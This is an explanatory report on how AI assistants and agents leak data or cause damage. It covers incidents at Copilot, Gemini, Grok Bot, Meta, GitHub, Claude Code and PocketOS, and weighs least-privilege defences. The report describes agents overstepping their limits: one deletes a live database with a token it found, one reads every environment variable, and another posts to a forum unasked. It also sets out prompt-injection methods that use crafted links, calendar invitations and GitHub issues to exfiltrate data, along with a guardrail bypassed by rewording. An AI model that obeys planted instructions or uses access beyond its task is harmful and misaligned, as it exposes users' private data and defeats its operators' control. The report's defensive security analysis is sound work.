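A year later, the data security company Varonis described another way to extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot in *SearchLeak* (2026). It found that a link to Copilot's search page could contain a request, which Copilot would carry out as soon as the page opened. An attacker could send the link by any means, and tools that block suspicious links were unlikely to flag it because it led to a real Microsoft address. One click made Copilot search the victim's mail and put what it found in the address of an image.

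Microsoft's software turned such images into harmless text, but only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as Copilot wrote it, and requested the image before the protection took effect. The content security policy failed in the same way as in EchoLeak. It allowed images from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which can fetch images from other sites.

Microsoft patched the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, and rated it critical, although its CVSS scores were only 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the National Vulnerability Database, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). In August 2026 Microsoft patched yet another flaw found by Varonis, also exploited through a crafted link. It affected both the personal and business versions of Copilot, according to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed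 Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026).

Data could therefore leave the company again after the EchoLeak fix, through Bing instead of Teams. EchoLeak's instructions were in a message that Copilot retrieved, while SearchLeak's arrived in the search box, where users enter their own requests. Training a model to treat instructions in mail as untrusted would have protected less against SearchLeak, so better models may not be enough to solve the problem. SearchLeak was also worse in one respect, because the attacker could choose what Copilot looked for instead of relying on what the employee's question brought up. Varonis' demonstration obtained the subject line of an email containing a security code.

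### The Gemini invitation study

Outsiders can reach an assistant even more easily through a calendar. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked three versions of Google's Gemini assistant: the web application, the mobile application and Google Assistant. They assumed the attacker had a laptop and the victim's email address but no special knowledge of how to attack AI models. The attacker sends an invitation or an email, or shares a document, with instructions in the title or subject line. Nothing happens until the user asks something ordinary, such as what meetings are coming up this week. The researchers ran the attacks only on their own accounts.

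Gemini has a central model that plans the work and assigns parts of it to specialised agents, such as those for the calendar, mail and home devices. Google had limited what one compromised agent could do by letting only the central model start other agents and having each agent share only its results. But the results of a calendar search include event titles, so the stranger's text still reached the central model. In many of the attacks, the text had no effect until the user next replied, often just to say thanks, and the central model then started an agent unrelated to calendars.

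This let someone who could only add a calendar event use whatever Gemini could use. In the mildest cases, the assistant read out abuse or recommended an investment. It also deleted meetings, switched on a boiler and opened the windows of a flat. On Android phones, where Gemini can open other apps, it started a Zoom call that filmed the user. It also opened a web page whose address contained the titles of six of the user's meetings and, in a separate test, one whose address contained the subject of an email.

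The paper describes 14 scenarios but does not include new demonstrations of them all. The evidence that disinformation can be planted in Gemini's long-term memory comes from an earlier demonstration by someone else. The phishing and self-spreading email attacks are inferred from the results of the paper's other experiments.

To rate the risks, the researchers adapted a standard from the car industry. They rated each attack's impact by its worst financial, operational, safety or privacy effect on the user. Its likelihood was the average of six scores from 0 to 3, covering the equipment, expertise, opportunity, prior knowledge and preparation time an attacker needs, and how much the user has to do. Most of the attacks averaged 2.5, which counts as "very likely". The researchers then rated the attacks again, assuming Google had adopted a set of defences they proposed.

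| Scenarios | Risk as tested | Risk with the proposed defences |
|---|---|---|
| Filming the user, opening windows, stealing email, self-spreading attack | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing meeting details, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Abusive speech, boiler, lights, locating the user | High | Low |
| Spam, deleting events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

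Nassi and colleagues put the share of threats rated high or worse at 73%, but their own list gives 10 of 14, or 71%, which is a minor difference. The right-hand column of the table needs more caution because it rests on the researchers' untested judgement of how hard the defences would be to defeat. They assumed an attacker would need a cluster of specialised processors, expert knowledge, details of Google's safeguards and months of preparation. These assumptions bring the average likelihood down to 1.17, just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". If one of the six scores were a point higher, the attacks would become "moderately likely" and the most harmful of them would be a high risk again.

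The ratings also concern private individuals. An employer may not care about the boiler, but it might well consider the theft of meeting details the worst item on the list if the meetings concern a takeover.

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. In a statement for the paper, Google said it had sped up work on several defences. It said Gemini now asked users to confirm sensitive actions in more cases, handled suspicious links more strictly and used classifiers to filter out malicious instructions. Google reran the original attacks and many variations, and said the defences held. It also called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had carried out the attacks on Google's working products and filmed them.

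### How a calendar entry carries data out

In January 2026 the security company Miggo described an attack on Gemini that used instructions in the description of a calendar invitation (SiliconANGLE, *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data*, 2026). When the user asked about their schedule, Gemini read the details of all the relevant events, including the attacker's. It then created a new event and wrote a summary of the user's private meetings in the new event's description, so the attack needed neither a web page nor an image to get the data out.

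TechRadar's *A Google Gemini security flaw let hackers use calendar invites* quotes Miggo as saying that the attacker could see this new event "in many enterprise calendar configurations". In TechRadar's own, slightly different summary, Gemini adds the attacker to the event. Miggo also said the theft required no direct action by the user, although someone had to ask the assistant a question, as with EchoLeak. Google has since blocked the attack.

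An assistant that can create events in a company calendar can also use them to send text to other people. Guests receive an event's text by invitation, and anyone with permission to see the calendar's details may be able to read it. This is easy to miss because people usually think of creating an event as making a note in their own diary, and the names of permission scopes refer to creating or editing, not sending. An administrator who denies an assistant permission to send mail may therefore believe it cannot pass on what it reads, even though it can do so through the calendar.

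Link filters and lists of approved image sites, which defend against some of the earlier attacks, don't help when the data stays in Google Calendar and the attacker reads it there. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* describes the attack as bypassing the calendar's privacy controls. Those controls limited what the attacker could read directly, but they did not stop Gemini, which had the user's access to the private meetings, from copying the contents into an event with a wider audience.

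A confirmation step could help, but only if it shows the event's full description and who will be able to read it. A prompt with only a title and time would look harmless. Google's *Create & manage your calendar events with Gemini Apps* says users can undo an action from the notification that confirms it. Undoing can fix a meeting set for the wrong day, but it does not recover information that someone has already read.

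Another such flaw was found in Google's business products the same winter as Miggo's. OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025) records a zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise that exposed company mail, calendars and documents. Google fixed it before it caused any known harm.

### What narrower access would have prevented, and at what price

The most direct way to stop EchoLeak would have been to keep outside mail away from Copilot. Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) announced a data loss prevention rule that stops Copilot from citing, summarising or otherwise using messages from outside domains. The preview began in June 2026, a year after EchoLeak became public, and in November Microsoft postponed the start of general release from January to June 2027. The rule is off unless an administrator enables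 it.

That rule would have kept Copilot from retrieving Aim Labs' email, but also from retrieving mail from customers, suppliers or outside lawyers. Office 365 IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) tested the rule with a message from Google about payments. The message stayed in the inbox, but Copilot could not find it. The rule covers mail that arrived before the company switched it on, so an employee who asks the same question a day later may get a different answer without knowing why. It also treats mail from a sister company as external if that company has its own Microsoft 365 organisation.

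For a sales or purchasing team, this removes much of the reason for having the assistant. Office 365 IT Pros suggests applying the rule only to likely targets of attack, such as executives, by using administrative units, which are groups of accounts with their own policies. However, executives are also among the people with the most outside correspondence to summarise. According to an older version of Microsoft's documentation, its Copilot rules do not support administrative units, so a company would need to test this first.

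Blocking Copilot's answers from loading images through services that relay requests to other sites would have disrupted users much less, since they would have lost some pictures and previews. EchoLeak's email could still have distorted an answer, but the data would not have leaked. Only Microsoft could make that change, however, and SearchLeak shows that blocking one relay does not block the others.

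The rule on outside mail would have only partly protected against SearchLeak. The instructions arrived in a link, and Copilot could still have searched internal mail and files. But the rule would have kept Copilot from reading login codes and password-reset messages sent by outside services, as they often are. A simpler restriction would have been to make the page wait for the user to press a key before running a search contained in a link. This would have stopped the search from starting automatically, but added a small delay whenever a colleague shared a useful search.

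In the Gemini study, much of the harm came from connections the assistant did not need to answer the user's question. Nassi and colleagues advise users to switch off every agent they can do without. An assistant that could read a calendar but not open applications could not have started the Zoom call or leaked meeting titles through the browser, though the user would have had to open video calls and web pages by hand. Read-only calendar access would have stopped the assistant from deleting meetings, but also from moving or booking them.

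Users can also set Google Calendar to add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user has responded by email. The stricter settings keep a stranger's text out of the calendar, but they also keep a new client's invitation from appearing there automatically. They do not stop a colleague or former friend who is already a known sender. The invitation also still arrives in the inbox, where an assistant with access to mail can read it.

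Miggo's theft required the assistant to both read the details of private meetings and create a new event. With only free/busy access, Gemini would have seen neither the attacker's instructions nor anything worth stealing, but it could not have answered when the user asked what the day's meetings were about. Read-only access to full details would have let it answer and still prevented the leak through a new event, but the user would have lost functions that Google advertises, such as turning an email into an appointment or adding the stages of a planned trip to the calendar.

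A less disruptive restriction would let the assistant create events that only the user can see, and require approval before it adds a guest or makes an event visible to others. Most personal reminders and travel plans would still work. But Google's calendar scopes do not separate private notes from invitations to outsiders, so a company cannot impose this limit through the access token and would need the connector or the assistant to enforce it.

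## Messaging: agents that tell the wrong people

The attacks on Copilot and Gemini required someone to plant instructions. An assistant can also disclose confidential information without an attacker, by posting it where the wrong people can read it. Filters that look for malicious text can't prevent this, because no malicious text is involved.

### Reading, posting and knowing the audience

Slack, a workplace chat service, gives applications separate permissions, called scopes, for reading and posting. The scope channels:history lets an application read messages in public channels, groups:history covers private channels, and im:history covers direct messages. The scope chat:write lets an application post in conversations it belongs to, and chat:write.public adds public channels it has not joined. A company can therefore let an agent read messages without letting it post, or the reverse. Google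 Chat's chat.bot permission does not allow this separation.

However, chat:write applies equally to a channel of three people and one of three thousand. An incoming webhook comes closer to least privilege. It is a web address that posts to a single channel, which someone picks when installing the application, so an agent that has only the webhook cannot post anywhere else. That is enough for a nightly sales report, but not for an assistant that has to answer people wherever they ask. These limits apply only to agents that connect through Slack's programming interface. An agent that signs in through a browser as its user can read and post wherever the user can.

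Scopes also don't specify who should hear what, which a discreet employee would know. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, passing on information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting in which people first shared it. Those norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is passed on. Suppose an employee tells her manager about her surgery so that he can arrange cover. If the manager's AI assistant then explains her absence in the team channel, it shares the information with new recipients and breaks the terms on which she disclosed it. The assistant had permission to read the manager's mail and post in the channel, but no scope records that she told him in confidence.

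Slack promises that its own assistant, Slackbot, will "only surface what you have access to". It also invites users to tag Slackbot in a channel, have it pull a discussion together and share the result with everyone there. The usual permission check covers only the person asking, so it does not stop the result from exposing information to other channel members, some of whom may have less access.

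Under a stricter design, the assistant would answer in a channel using only material that every member can open. If a manager asked in a channel of 40 people why a project had stopped, the assistant could not use the budget file that only she and two others can read. She would get a poorer answer than in a private chat and might not know why. The rule would not have helped the employee with the operation if her absence was also in a calendar the whole team could open. People who join a Slack channel later can usually read its history, so a remark that was safe among five colleagues may have fifty readers a year later.

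### Shane Mac's bank balances

In October 2026 Shane Mac, a technology executive and investor, said that an agent handling his personal finances had posted his bank balances in his company's Slack. Tangermann (2026), in *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank*, reports that the post also showed what Mac was spending his money on. No one had attacked the agent.

The agent was a Grok Bot, which Elon Musk's AI company had launched in beta two months earlier. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) presents Bots as teammates that sign in to the tools a person already uses and finish jobs on their own. A user can have several, for example a "chief of staff" that directs specialists. Copes's *A deep dive into Grok Bot* (2026) explains that each user gets one cloud computer, which all their Bots share.

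Signing in to a service on a shared computer gives access to every agent that uses the computer. Cursor's product documentation, *Work with Grok Bot*, warns that files and sign-ins on the computer "aren't isolated per Bot". A user who connects a bank for one Bot and Slack for another may think of these as separate decisions, but has, without meaning to, created a finance agent that can post at work.

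*Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) links the leak to this shared computer. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026), a short account on a Ukrainian news site, blames a mix-up between chat names. The two explanations are compatible, because the finance agent needed the shared connection to reach the company's Slack, where it picked the wrong one of two similarly named channels. If the names had been clearly different, the agent might have gone on using the connection for months without anyone noticing.

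People also confuse similar names and send messages to the wrong chat, but a person about to post a bank statement can usually see the channel's recent messages and recognize the people in it. An agent may get only a list of names. Slack gives each channel a unique ID, so a developer can prevent this mistake in a recurring report by setting its destination by ID instead of letting the model choose a channel by name. The tool could also return each channel's member count, which would at least give the model a sign that it may have picked the wrong one.

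Running each Bot on its own computer would have kept the bank connection separate from Slack. But the user would have to sign in several times and move files between Bots by hand, which defeats much of the purpose of a chief of staff. Deleting the offending Bot may still leave the other Bots with the bank connection. According to Cursor, deletion removes the Bot's profile, conversation and routines, but sign-ins can remain on the computer until the user cleans them up.

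Users also cannot rely solely on a Bot to remember an instruction never to discuss money at work. Cursor advises them to back safety boundaries with approvals and review rules "rather than memory alone". As with Gemini's calendar events, an approval would have helped only if the request showed Mac the full text and who could read it.

### Meta's two-hour exposure

In March 2026, an agent at Meta contributed to a much larger exposure without posting any confidential data itself. An employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, where an AI agent's answer appeared. An engineer followed the advice, which was wrong, and his changes exposed sensitive data to employees who were not authorized to see it. Down (2026), in *Meta AI agent’s instruction causes large sensitive data leak to employees*, reports that the data concerned both users and the company, and that Meta confirmed the leak.

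Futurism's *Panic Stations* reports that the incident lasted almost two hours and that Meta rated it "SEV1", the second-highest level on its internal scale. A Meta spokesperson said that "no user data was mishandled". That statement is compatible with the exposure, since it describes what employees did with the data, not what they could open. There is no sign that anyone misused the access.

Accounts differ on the agent's role in this. Down writes that the agent "instructed" the engineer, and Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026) calls it rogue. In some press accounts, an employee had asked the agent only to analyse a colleague's question, and it posted the answer on the forum without asking him first. But according to Slashdot, Meta's spokesperson told The Verge that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". She added that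 the engineer could have avoided the incident by knowing better or making other checks.

Meta's statement establishes that a person, not the agent, changed the access settings. It does not settle whether anyone had approved the post, because "providing a response" could mean a private answer to one employee or a public one on a forum. If the agent's task was only to help one employee, he would have read the answer first and might have caught the error. By posting it, the agent removed that check and showed the advice to people who had not asked for its help.

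Meta also argued, correctly, that a person could have given the same bad advice. One engineer following a forum post could expose a large amount of sensitive data, apparently without a second person's approval, and that weakness has nothing to do with AI. Requiring review of access changes would have protected Meta from bad advice whether it came from a person or an AI, but it would also have slowed routine repairs.

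The comparison with a person is less convincing for the decision to post. A colleague who answers in a forum does so under her own name, and readers may know whether she understands the system. She also has some reason to stay quiet if she is unsure. Meta's spokesperson pointed out that the engineer knew he was dealing with a bot, because a disclaimer in the footer marked the answer as automated and he had acknowledged this in the thread. The disclaimer evidently did not lead him to check the advice.

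Limiting the agent to writing drafts would have made a difference, because the employee who consulted it would have had to decide whether to publish the answer. He might have published it anyway, and a forum assistant that always waits for approval is slower and less useful, particularly at night. Narrowing what the agent could read would have made no difference, since the engineer supplied the access that mattered.

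### Testing agents' discretion

Researchers use controlled tests to measure how often agents misjudge an audience, because they cannot work this out from single incidents. Each test has to include sensitive information that the agent could leak, but many of the posts an office agent writes contain none. The results therefore do not measure what share of everyday posts leak data.

Academic researchers have built several tests around Nissenbaum's theory. For *PrivacyLens* (2024), Shao, Li and colleagues expanded 493 short descriptions of disclosures that would break a privacy norm, first into stories and then into records of an agent at work, with the user's request and the results of the tools it had used so far. The model had to take the final step, such as writing the message. GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in 26% of cases and Llama-3-70B in 39%, even with an instruction to protect privacy.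 The models did much better when the researchers asked them directly whether a disclosure would be acceptable, so they could recognise the norm but often failed to apply it when carrying out a task.

A later paper, *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025), tested models that remember their users. It used fictional people, each with more than 100 personal facts, and tasks that required sharing some of those facts but not others. A medical condition might belong in a letter to an insurer, for instance, but not in one to a landlord. Models disclosed up to 69% of the facts they should have withheld, and models that disclosed fewer of these facts often left out details the task required.

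In the same study, GPT-5's improper disclosures accumulated from 0.1% of the facts after one task to 9.6% after 40. The figure reached 25.1% over five runs of the same prompts, because the model leaked different facts on different runs. A successful trial run is therefore weak evidence that the next run will be safe. For an agent that posts every day, the cumulative figure is more relevant than the rate for a single message, since colleagues may remember earlier disclosures. Telling the models to be careful about privacy did not solve the problem, because they tended to share everything or nothing.

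Agents also have trouble keeping a secret that they need to do the job. A buyer's agent, for example, has to know the highest price its client will pay but must not reveal it. *MAGPIE* (Juneja et al., 2025) tested this with 200 tasks in which several agents had to work together while each held private information that affected the outcome. Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked up to 50.7% of the sensitive information and GPT-5 up to 35.1%, despite explicit instructions not to share it.

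Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the percentages don't measure the error rates of today's assistants. Training can also make models more discreet. Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on about 700 invented examples, rewarding them for including what a task required and leaving out the rest. The models disclosed less without becoming worse at their tasks, and the improvement carried over to PrivacyLens.

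Better judgement might not have helped Mac. These tests generally specify who will receive the message and measure whether the model chooses the right content. A model that correctly classifies bank balances as unsuitable for work will still post them in a company channel if it misidentifies the channel as private. The model also needs accurate information about the audience, which the connector has to supply.

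Some disclosures are also hard to classify without knowing how far a conversation has gone. In *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, Landymore (2026) mentions a man who said that Meta's Muse agent gave his address to strangers on Facebook Marketplace without his knowledge and sent them to his home. People who sell a sofa online also give out their address, but normally to one buyer, after agreeing on a sale. Whether the agent should share an address depends on who receives it and when, and a rule that classified all addresses as secret would stop it from arranging for buyers to collect their purchases.

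### Colleagues who never agreed

Mac's agent exposed the person who had chosen to use it, but most of the people whose messages an agent reads in a shared channel have made no such choice. Only the employee who connects the agent sees the consent screen. If that employee is in a private channel with eleven others, delegated access can let the agent read everything all twelve have written there.

The chance of this grows quickly with the size of the channel. If each of the twelve members independently has a one-in-ten chance of connecting an agent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. Avoiding such tools herself gives a member little protection, and she may not know that an agent is present, since some employees connect tools without approval.

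An agent with this kind of access can also retain remarks that colleagues in a channel would mostly forget. Cursor says that a Grok Bot retains important facts and summaries from its work. If the agent has summarised a complaint about a manager, deleting the original Slack message does not by itself delete the summary. Months later, the agent's user can ask a question and get an answer that draws on the complaint, without having looked for it.

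Employers can read across channels as well. Briefs' *Salesforce CEO Uses AI To Read Worker Slack Chats* (2026) reports that Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff said on a podcast that Slack's AI agent scans every direct message and channel to find workers' complaints. It adds that, under Slack's policy, the company owns all the content in its workspace. Slack tells users that their interactions with Slackbot are private, but that promise covers what they say to the assistant, not the messages between employees that Benioff described. An employer may have the authority to read those messages, subject to data protection law, but its staff wrote them expecting that nobody would have time to do so.

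An agent's presence is more obvious in products where a whole team shares it. Slack Code, which Slack announced in August 2026, places coding agents such as Claude Code and Devin in dedicated channels where a team can watch and direct them. *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal* (Nuñez, 2026) describes this as a change from one person working with one agent where nobody else could see. A colleague who spots the agent's mistake can now correct it before anyone acts on it. But more people also see the mistake from the start, and one reader who follows bad advice is enough to cause harm, as happened on Meta's forum.

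xAI has moved in the same direction with Grok Team Bots, which let a team share one agent in xAI's app and in Slack, according to Digital Matters' *What Are Grok Team Bots?* (2026). A shared agent that remembers its work has to keep track of who told it what. If a team leader asks it for help with a colleague's poor performance review, and the colleague later asks what she should work on, the most helpful answer may draw on the earlier conversation. Both of them have permission to use the agent, so controlling who may talk to it does not solve the problem.

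A team can reduce these risks by giving each channel its own agent memory, announcing when an agent joins, and keeping agents out of channels that deal with personnel or health. Separate memories mean that people must repeat themselves, and an agent kept out of a channel cannot summarise it for someone returning from leave. An announcement takes almost no effort, but it only warns colleagues. Those who object may have nowhere else to do their work, and the agent can usually read what they wrote before it joined.

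## Code repositories: access tokens that cover private and public projects

On GitHub, the largest service for storing and sharing code, one account can hold both a company's private repositories and public projects that anyone on the internet can read. An agent's mistake there can therefore expose private information to the public, whereas a post in the wrong Slack channel reaches colleagues.

To fix a bug, a coding agent has to read one project, run its tests and propose a change. The tests usually run on the developer's computer or a rented one, where the agent must be able to run commands, but they may not need access to GitHub. To propose the change, the agent creates a branch (a separate line of work on the code), saves its edited files there and opens a pull request for a person to review.

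### What a "repo" token covers

Developers often connect an agent to GitHub with a classic personal access token. The token's scopes limit what the agent can do, but not which projects it can do it in. GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* describes repo, the scope for private code, as full access to public and private repositories. It covers reading and changing code, managing collaborators and setting up webhooks, which notify an outside address when something happens in a project. It also covers some of an organisation's resources, such as team memberships.

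The token cannot exceed its user's own permissions, and deleting a repository requires a separate scope, delete_repo. But GitHub has no classic scope that gives read-only access to private code, so a developer who only wants an agent to explain a private program must also let it change the program. The narrower public_repo scope excludes private repositories but still allows writing to public ones.

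*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) compares the access an agent gets through GitHub's own connector with the access it needs for one task. A classic token with the repo scope gives the agent about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, and they work in any repository the user can access. To summarize one project's open issues, the agent needs only two read-only tools in one repository.

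If a developer can reach 60 repositories, the broad token lets the agent use any of the 16 writing tools on any of them, which gives 16 × 60 = 960 combinations of tool and repository. GitHub's newer fine-grained tokens can be limited to chosen repositories and permissions. If the token covers one repository and the connector offers only the tools for creating a branch, pushing files and opening a pull request, the agent has 3 × 1 = 3 combinations.

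The figure of 960 is slightly too high because one of the 16 tools in the list GitHub (2026) published in June creates a new repository rather than acting on the existing 60. Counting that tool once gives 901. The developer may also have only read access to some of the projects, and most of the tools that make changes would fail there.

More importantly, the count weights all write actions equally, so commenting on an issue counts as much as merging a pull request, which can put unreviewed code into a product. It also leaves out read access, although an agent that can read 60 repositories and write to a single public one could publish the contents of all of them. And it covers only the connector's tools, while a thief with the broad token could also add collaborators or webhooks. Even the narrow token would let a thief delete files, because GitHub doesn't separate permission to delete files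 from permission to change them.

The three remaining tools don't guarantee a review either. The tool for pushing files accepts any branch name, so the agent could write directly to the main branch unless the repository's rules forbid it.

Surplus tools matter more because some agents use them. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six chose a more powerful tool than they needed over 30% of the time.

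### From a public issue to private data

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed how a stranger could use such a token without stealing it. The company's *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test account with several private repositories and one public project, a Pacman game. Anyone on GitHub can open an issue in a public project, and the researchers opened one that contained instructions for an agent. They then asked Claude 4 Opus, connected to the account, to look at the project's open issues.

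The agent read the planted issue, opened the private repositories and copied what it found into a pull request in the public project. The pull request named the private projects and disclosed the invented user's salary and plan to move to South America. The agent could have exposed private code in the same way.

The agent was a confused deputy because it had permission to read the private repositories and the person who wrote the issue did not. Willison pointed out that GitHub's connector alone gave the agent private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Invariant found no flaw in the connector's code and concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by itself.

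Claude's desktop application normally asks the user to confirm each tool call, so the user had a chance to stop the leak. Invariant notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. People who nearly always click "yes" are likely to miss the rare request they should refuse, though the figure doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests were presumably legitimate.

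The same issue might well fail against today's models, but a narrower token would have protected the private repositories whatever the model did. Parkinson and colleagues say a fine-grained token with read access to the one public project would have prevented the attack. The classic public_repo scope would also have blocked access to the private repositories.

An access token limited to one task may not cover the next. Fixing a failing build requires writing code, and the job after that may involve another repository. A developer who has to create a new token for each task will soon be tempted to create one that covers everything. Parkinson and colleagues propose expanding and narrowing access to match the task, but they have not yet tested this on real agents.

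Invariant recommends a rule that lets an agent work in only one repository per session, which its own product can enforce. The rule would have stopped the agent from moving between the public game and the private projects. It would also hinder a developer who changes a shared library and must then update the programs that use it.

### What GitHub has changed

GitHub has since added protections to its connector. In August 2025 it began checking tool calls that involve public repositories and blocking any that contain passwords or keys. In December it let users turn on individual tools, started removing hidden text from issues and pull requests, and introduced an optional lockdown mode, which keeps the agent from seeing text in public projects written by people who lack permission to change the code. In January 2026 it began hiding tools that a classic token's scopes don't cover.

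| Protection | On by default? | Would it have stopped Invariant's attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking passwords and keys | Yes | No, because a salary is neither |
| Removing hidden text | Yes | No, because the instructions were visible |
| Lockdown mode | No | Probably, because a stranger wrote the issue |
| Choosing single tools | No | Yes, if the user left out every tool that writes |
| Hiding tools the token doesn't cover | Yes, for classic tokens | No, because the repo scope covers them |

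GitHub's automatic protections would therefore not have stopped this attack, and the optional ones that would have worked make the agent less useful. Lockdown mode hides outsiders' bug reports from the agent, but sorting those reports is one of the main reasons to use an agent on a public project. GitHub warned that its check for passwords would not stop leaks of other data, and advised users to choose tokens with as few permissions as possible.

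Lockdown mode had its own confused-deputy problem. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026) describes a flaw in connectors that several people shared over a network. The software kept the credentials of the first person to sign in and used them for everyone else's lockdown checks.

In July 2026, a public issue again led an agent to leak private data, this time through GitHub Agentic Workflows, a new feature that starts an agent automatically when something happens in a repository. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that the security firm Noma opened an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive and asked about a file in a private repository. The agent answered in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but a small change in wording bypassed them.

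The workflow Noma tested started when an issue was assigned, according to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026). Noma's research lead said an attacker needed only to open an issue and wait, but a maintainer or an automatic rule still had to assign it. Unlike in Invariant's demonstration, nobody had to ask the agent a question, and possibly nobody was watching when it replied.

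The Next Web calls GitLost a flaw that no code change can fix, whereas Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blames a badly configured workflow. Both are partly right. No patch can make a model immune to planted instructions, but the workflow could read the organisation's private repositories only because someone had given it that access. An agent that answers public issues rarely needs it. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, similarly concludes that the planted text started the incident and excessive access determined what the attacker could reach.

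Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2022 study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows. Most of those workflows probably ran fixed scripts, which do the same thing whatever a stranger writes in an issue. *GitInject* (2026) warns that agents now inherit the workflow's token and can run commands and post public comments while reading strangers' text.

Agents have also moved private material into public projects during routine work. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports that the screenshots came from more than 300 organisations and included billing records. The agents posted them during code reviews, where posting one is a normal way to show that a change works.

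### Passwords stored beside the code

A program that uses a database needs the password for it. Developers often put such passwords in configuration files in the project folder, or in environment variables, which are named values that a computer makes available to the programs it runs. Many of these passwords end up online. GitGuardian found 28.65 million new passwords, keys and tokens in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before, according to The Hacker News' *The Credential Layer Is Expanding Faster Than Security Teams Can See It* (2026).

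*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, November 2026) describes a coding assistant that exposed live passwords during a routine code review. When it could not find a configuration file, it read all the environment variables on the computer, including passwords for production systems and tokens for personnel systems. It had also repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions.

TechRadar tagged the article with a product from NordLayer, a security company, so the account may come from a vendor with something to sell. The behaviour is plausible, though, because an agent looking for one setting will often open the whole file, as a person would. The agent's tool then passes the full text, including any password, to the model, which usually means sending it to the AI provider's servers. The password may also remain in a saved transcript or reappear in the agent's review. A careful company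 would have to replace it even if no outsider had seen it.

Warning the assistant would not have been a lasting fix because, as Udinmwen points out, agents lack institutional memory, and a correction in one session may have no effect in the next. A rule that stops the agent's tools from opening certain files doesn't depend on its memory, but the rule must also cover the command line, which Google's Antigravity used to get around such a block.

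Reading such a file can give an agent new access, because a password, like a token, works for whoever presents it. Suppose an agent is only allowed to read one repository, and a file there contains the password of an account that can delete customer records. The agent can already run commands, because it needs them for the tests, so it can sign in to the database and delete the records even though nobody granted it access to the database. In the PocketOS case, the agent used a long-lived token it had found in its workspace.

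Parkinson and colleagues therefore define an agent's effective authority as everything it can cause a system to do, directly or through any credential within its reach. By that definition, an agent holding the token with three pairs of tool and repository could still have control of a company's customer data. An administrator can look up the token's permissions on GitHub, but would have to search every file the agent can open to find the rest of the agent's authority. The researchers consider reliably accounting for all this authority an unsolved problem.

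Coding agents can also write secrets into the project folder. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for permission before it runs a command. If the developer chooses "don't ask again", it saves the approved command in a settings file in the project folder, often word for word, including any password. When the developer later publishes the project, that file may be published too.

*Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security firm Apiiro found 2,539 credentials exposed in this and related ways in 1,994 public repositories. *Claude Code допоміг злити на GitHub 31 тисячу паролів і ключів* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that 1,122 of the file's over 104,000 public copies, or about 1%, contained real secrets. GitGuardian's search found 31,088 secrets, of which 5,343 still worked when found. In 263 repositories, the AI agent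 or its automated GitHub workflow had itself committed the secrets.

Anthropic's documentation advised developers to keep the file out of version control, but the software did not exclude it from the repository automatically. Users had reported the problem since August 2025. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code's development, said the team was considering a built-in check for secrets and changes to how permissions work. Developers who have already published such a file have to replace every password and key it contained, because deleting the file leaves the old version in the repository's history.

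## Production systems: the PocketOS deletion and the Amazon outage

PocketOS is a small company that makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database while working on a routine task in a test copy of the software. AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* lists the company as both the party harmed and the deployer of the agent. No attacker was involved. The agent had found a token with far more permissions than its purpose required, and Railway, which hosted the database, carried out the deletion immediately.

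### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He was using Cursor, an AI coding program, with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage unit where Railway keeps a database's contents.

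To do that, it needed a token, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, the addresses customers use to reach the service. The agent used it in a single request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to send Railway instructions. The request deleted the volume, which held the live data, in nine seconds.

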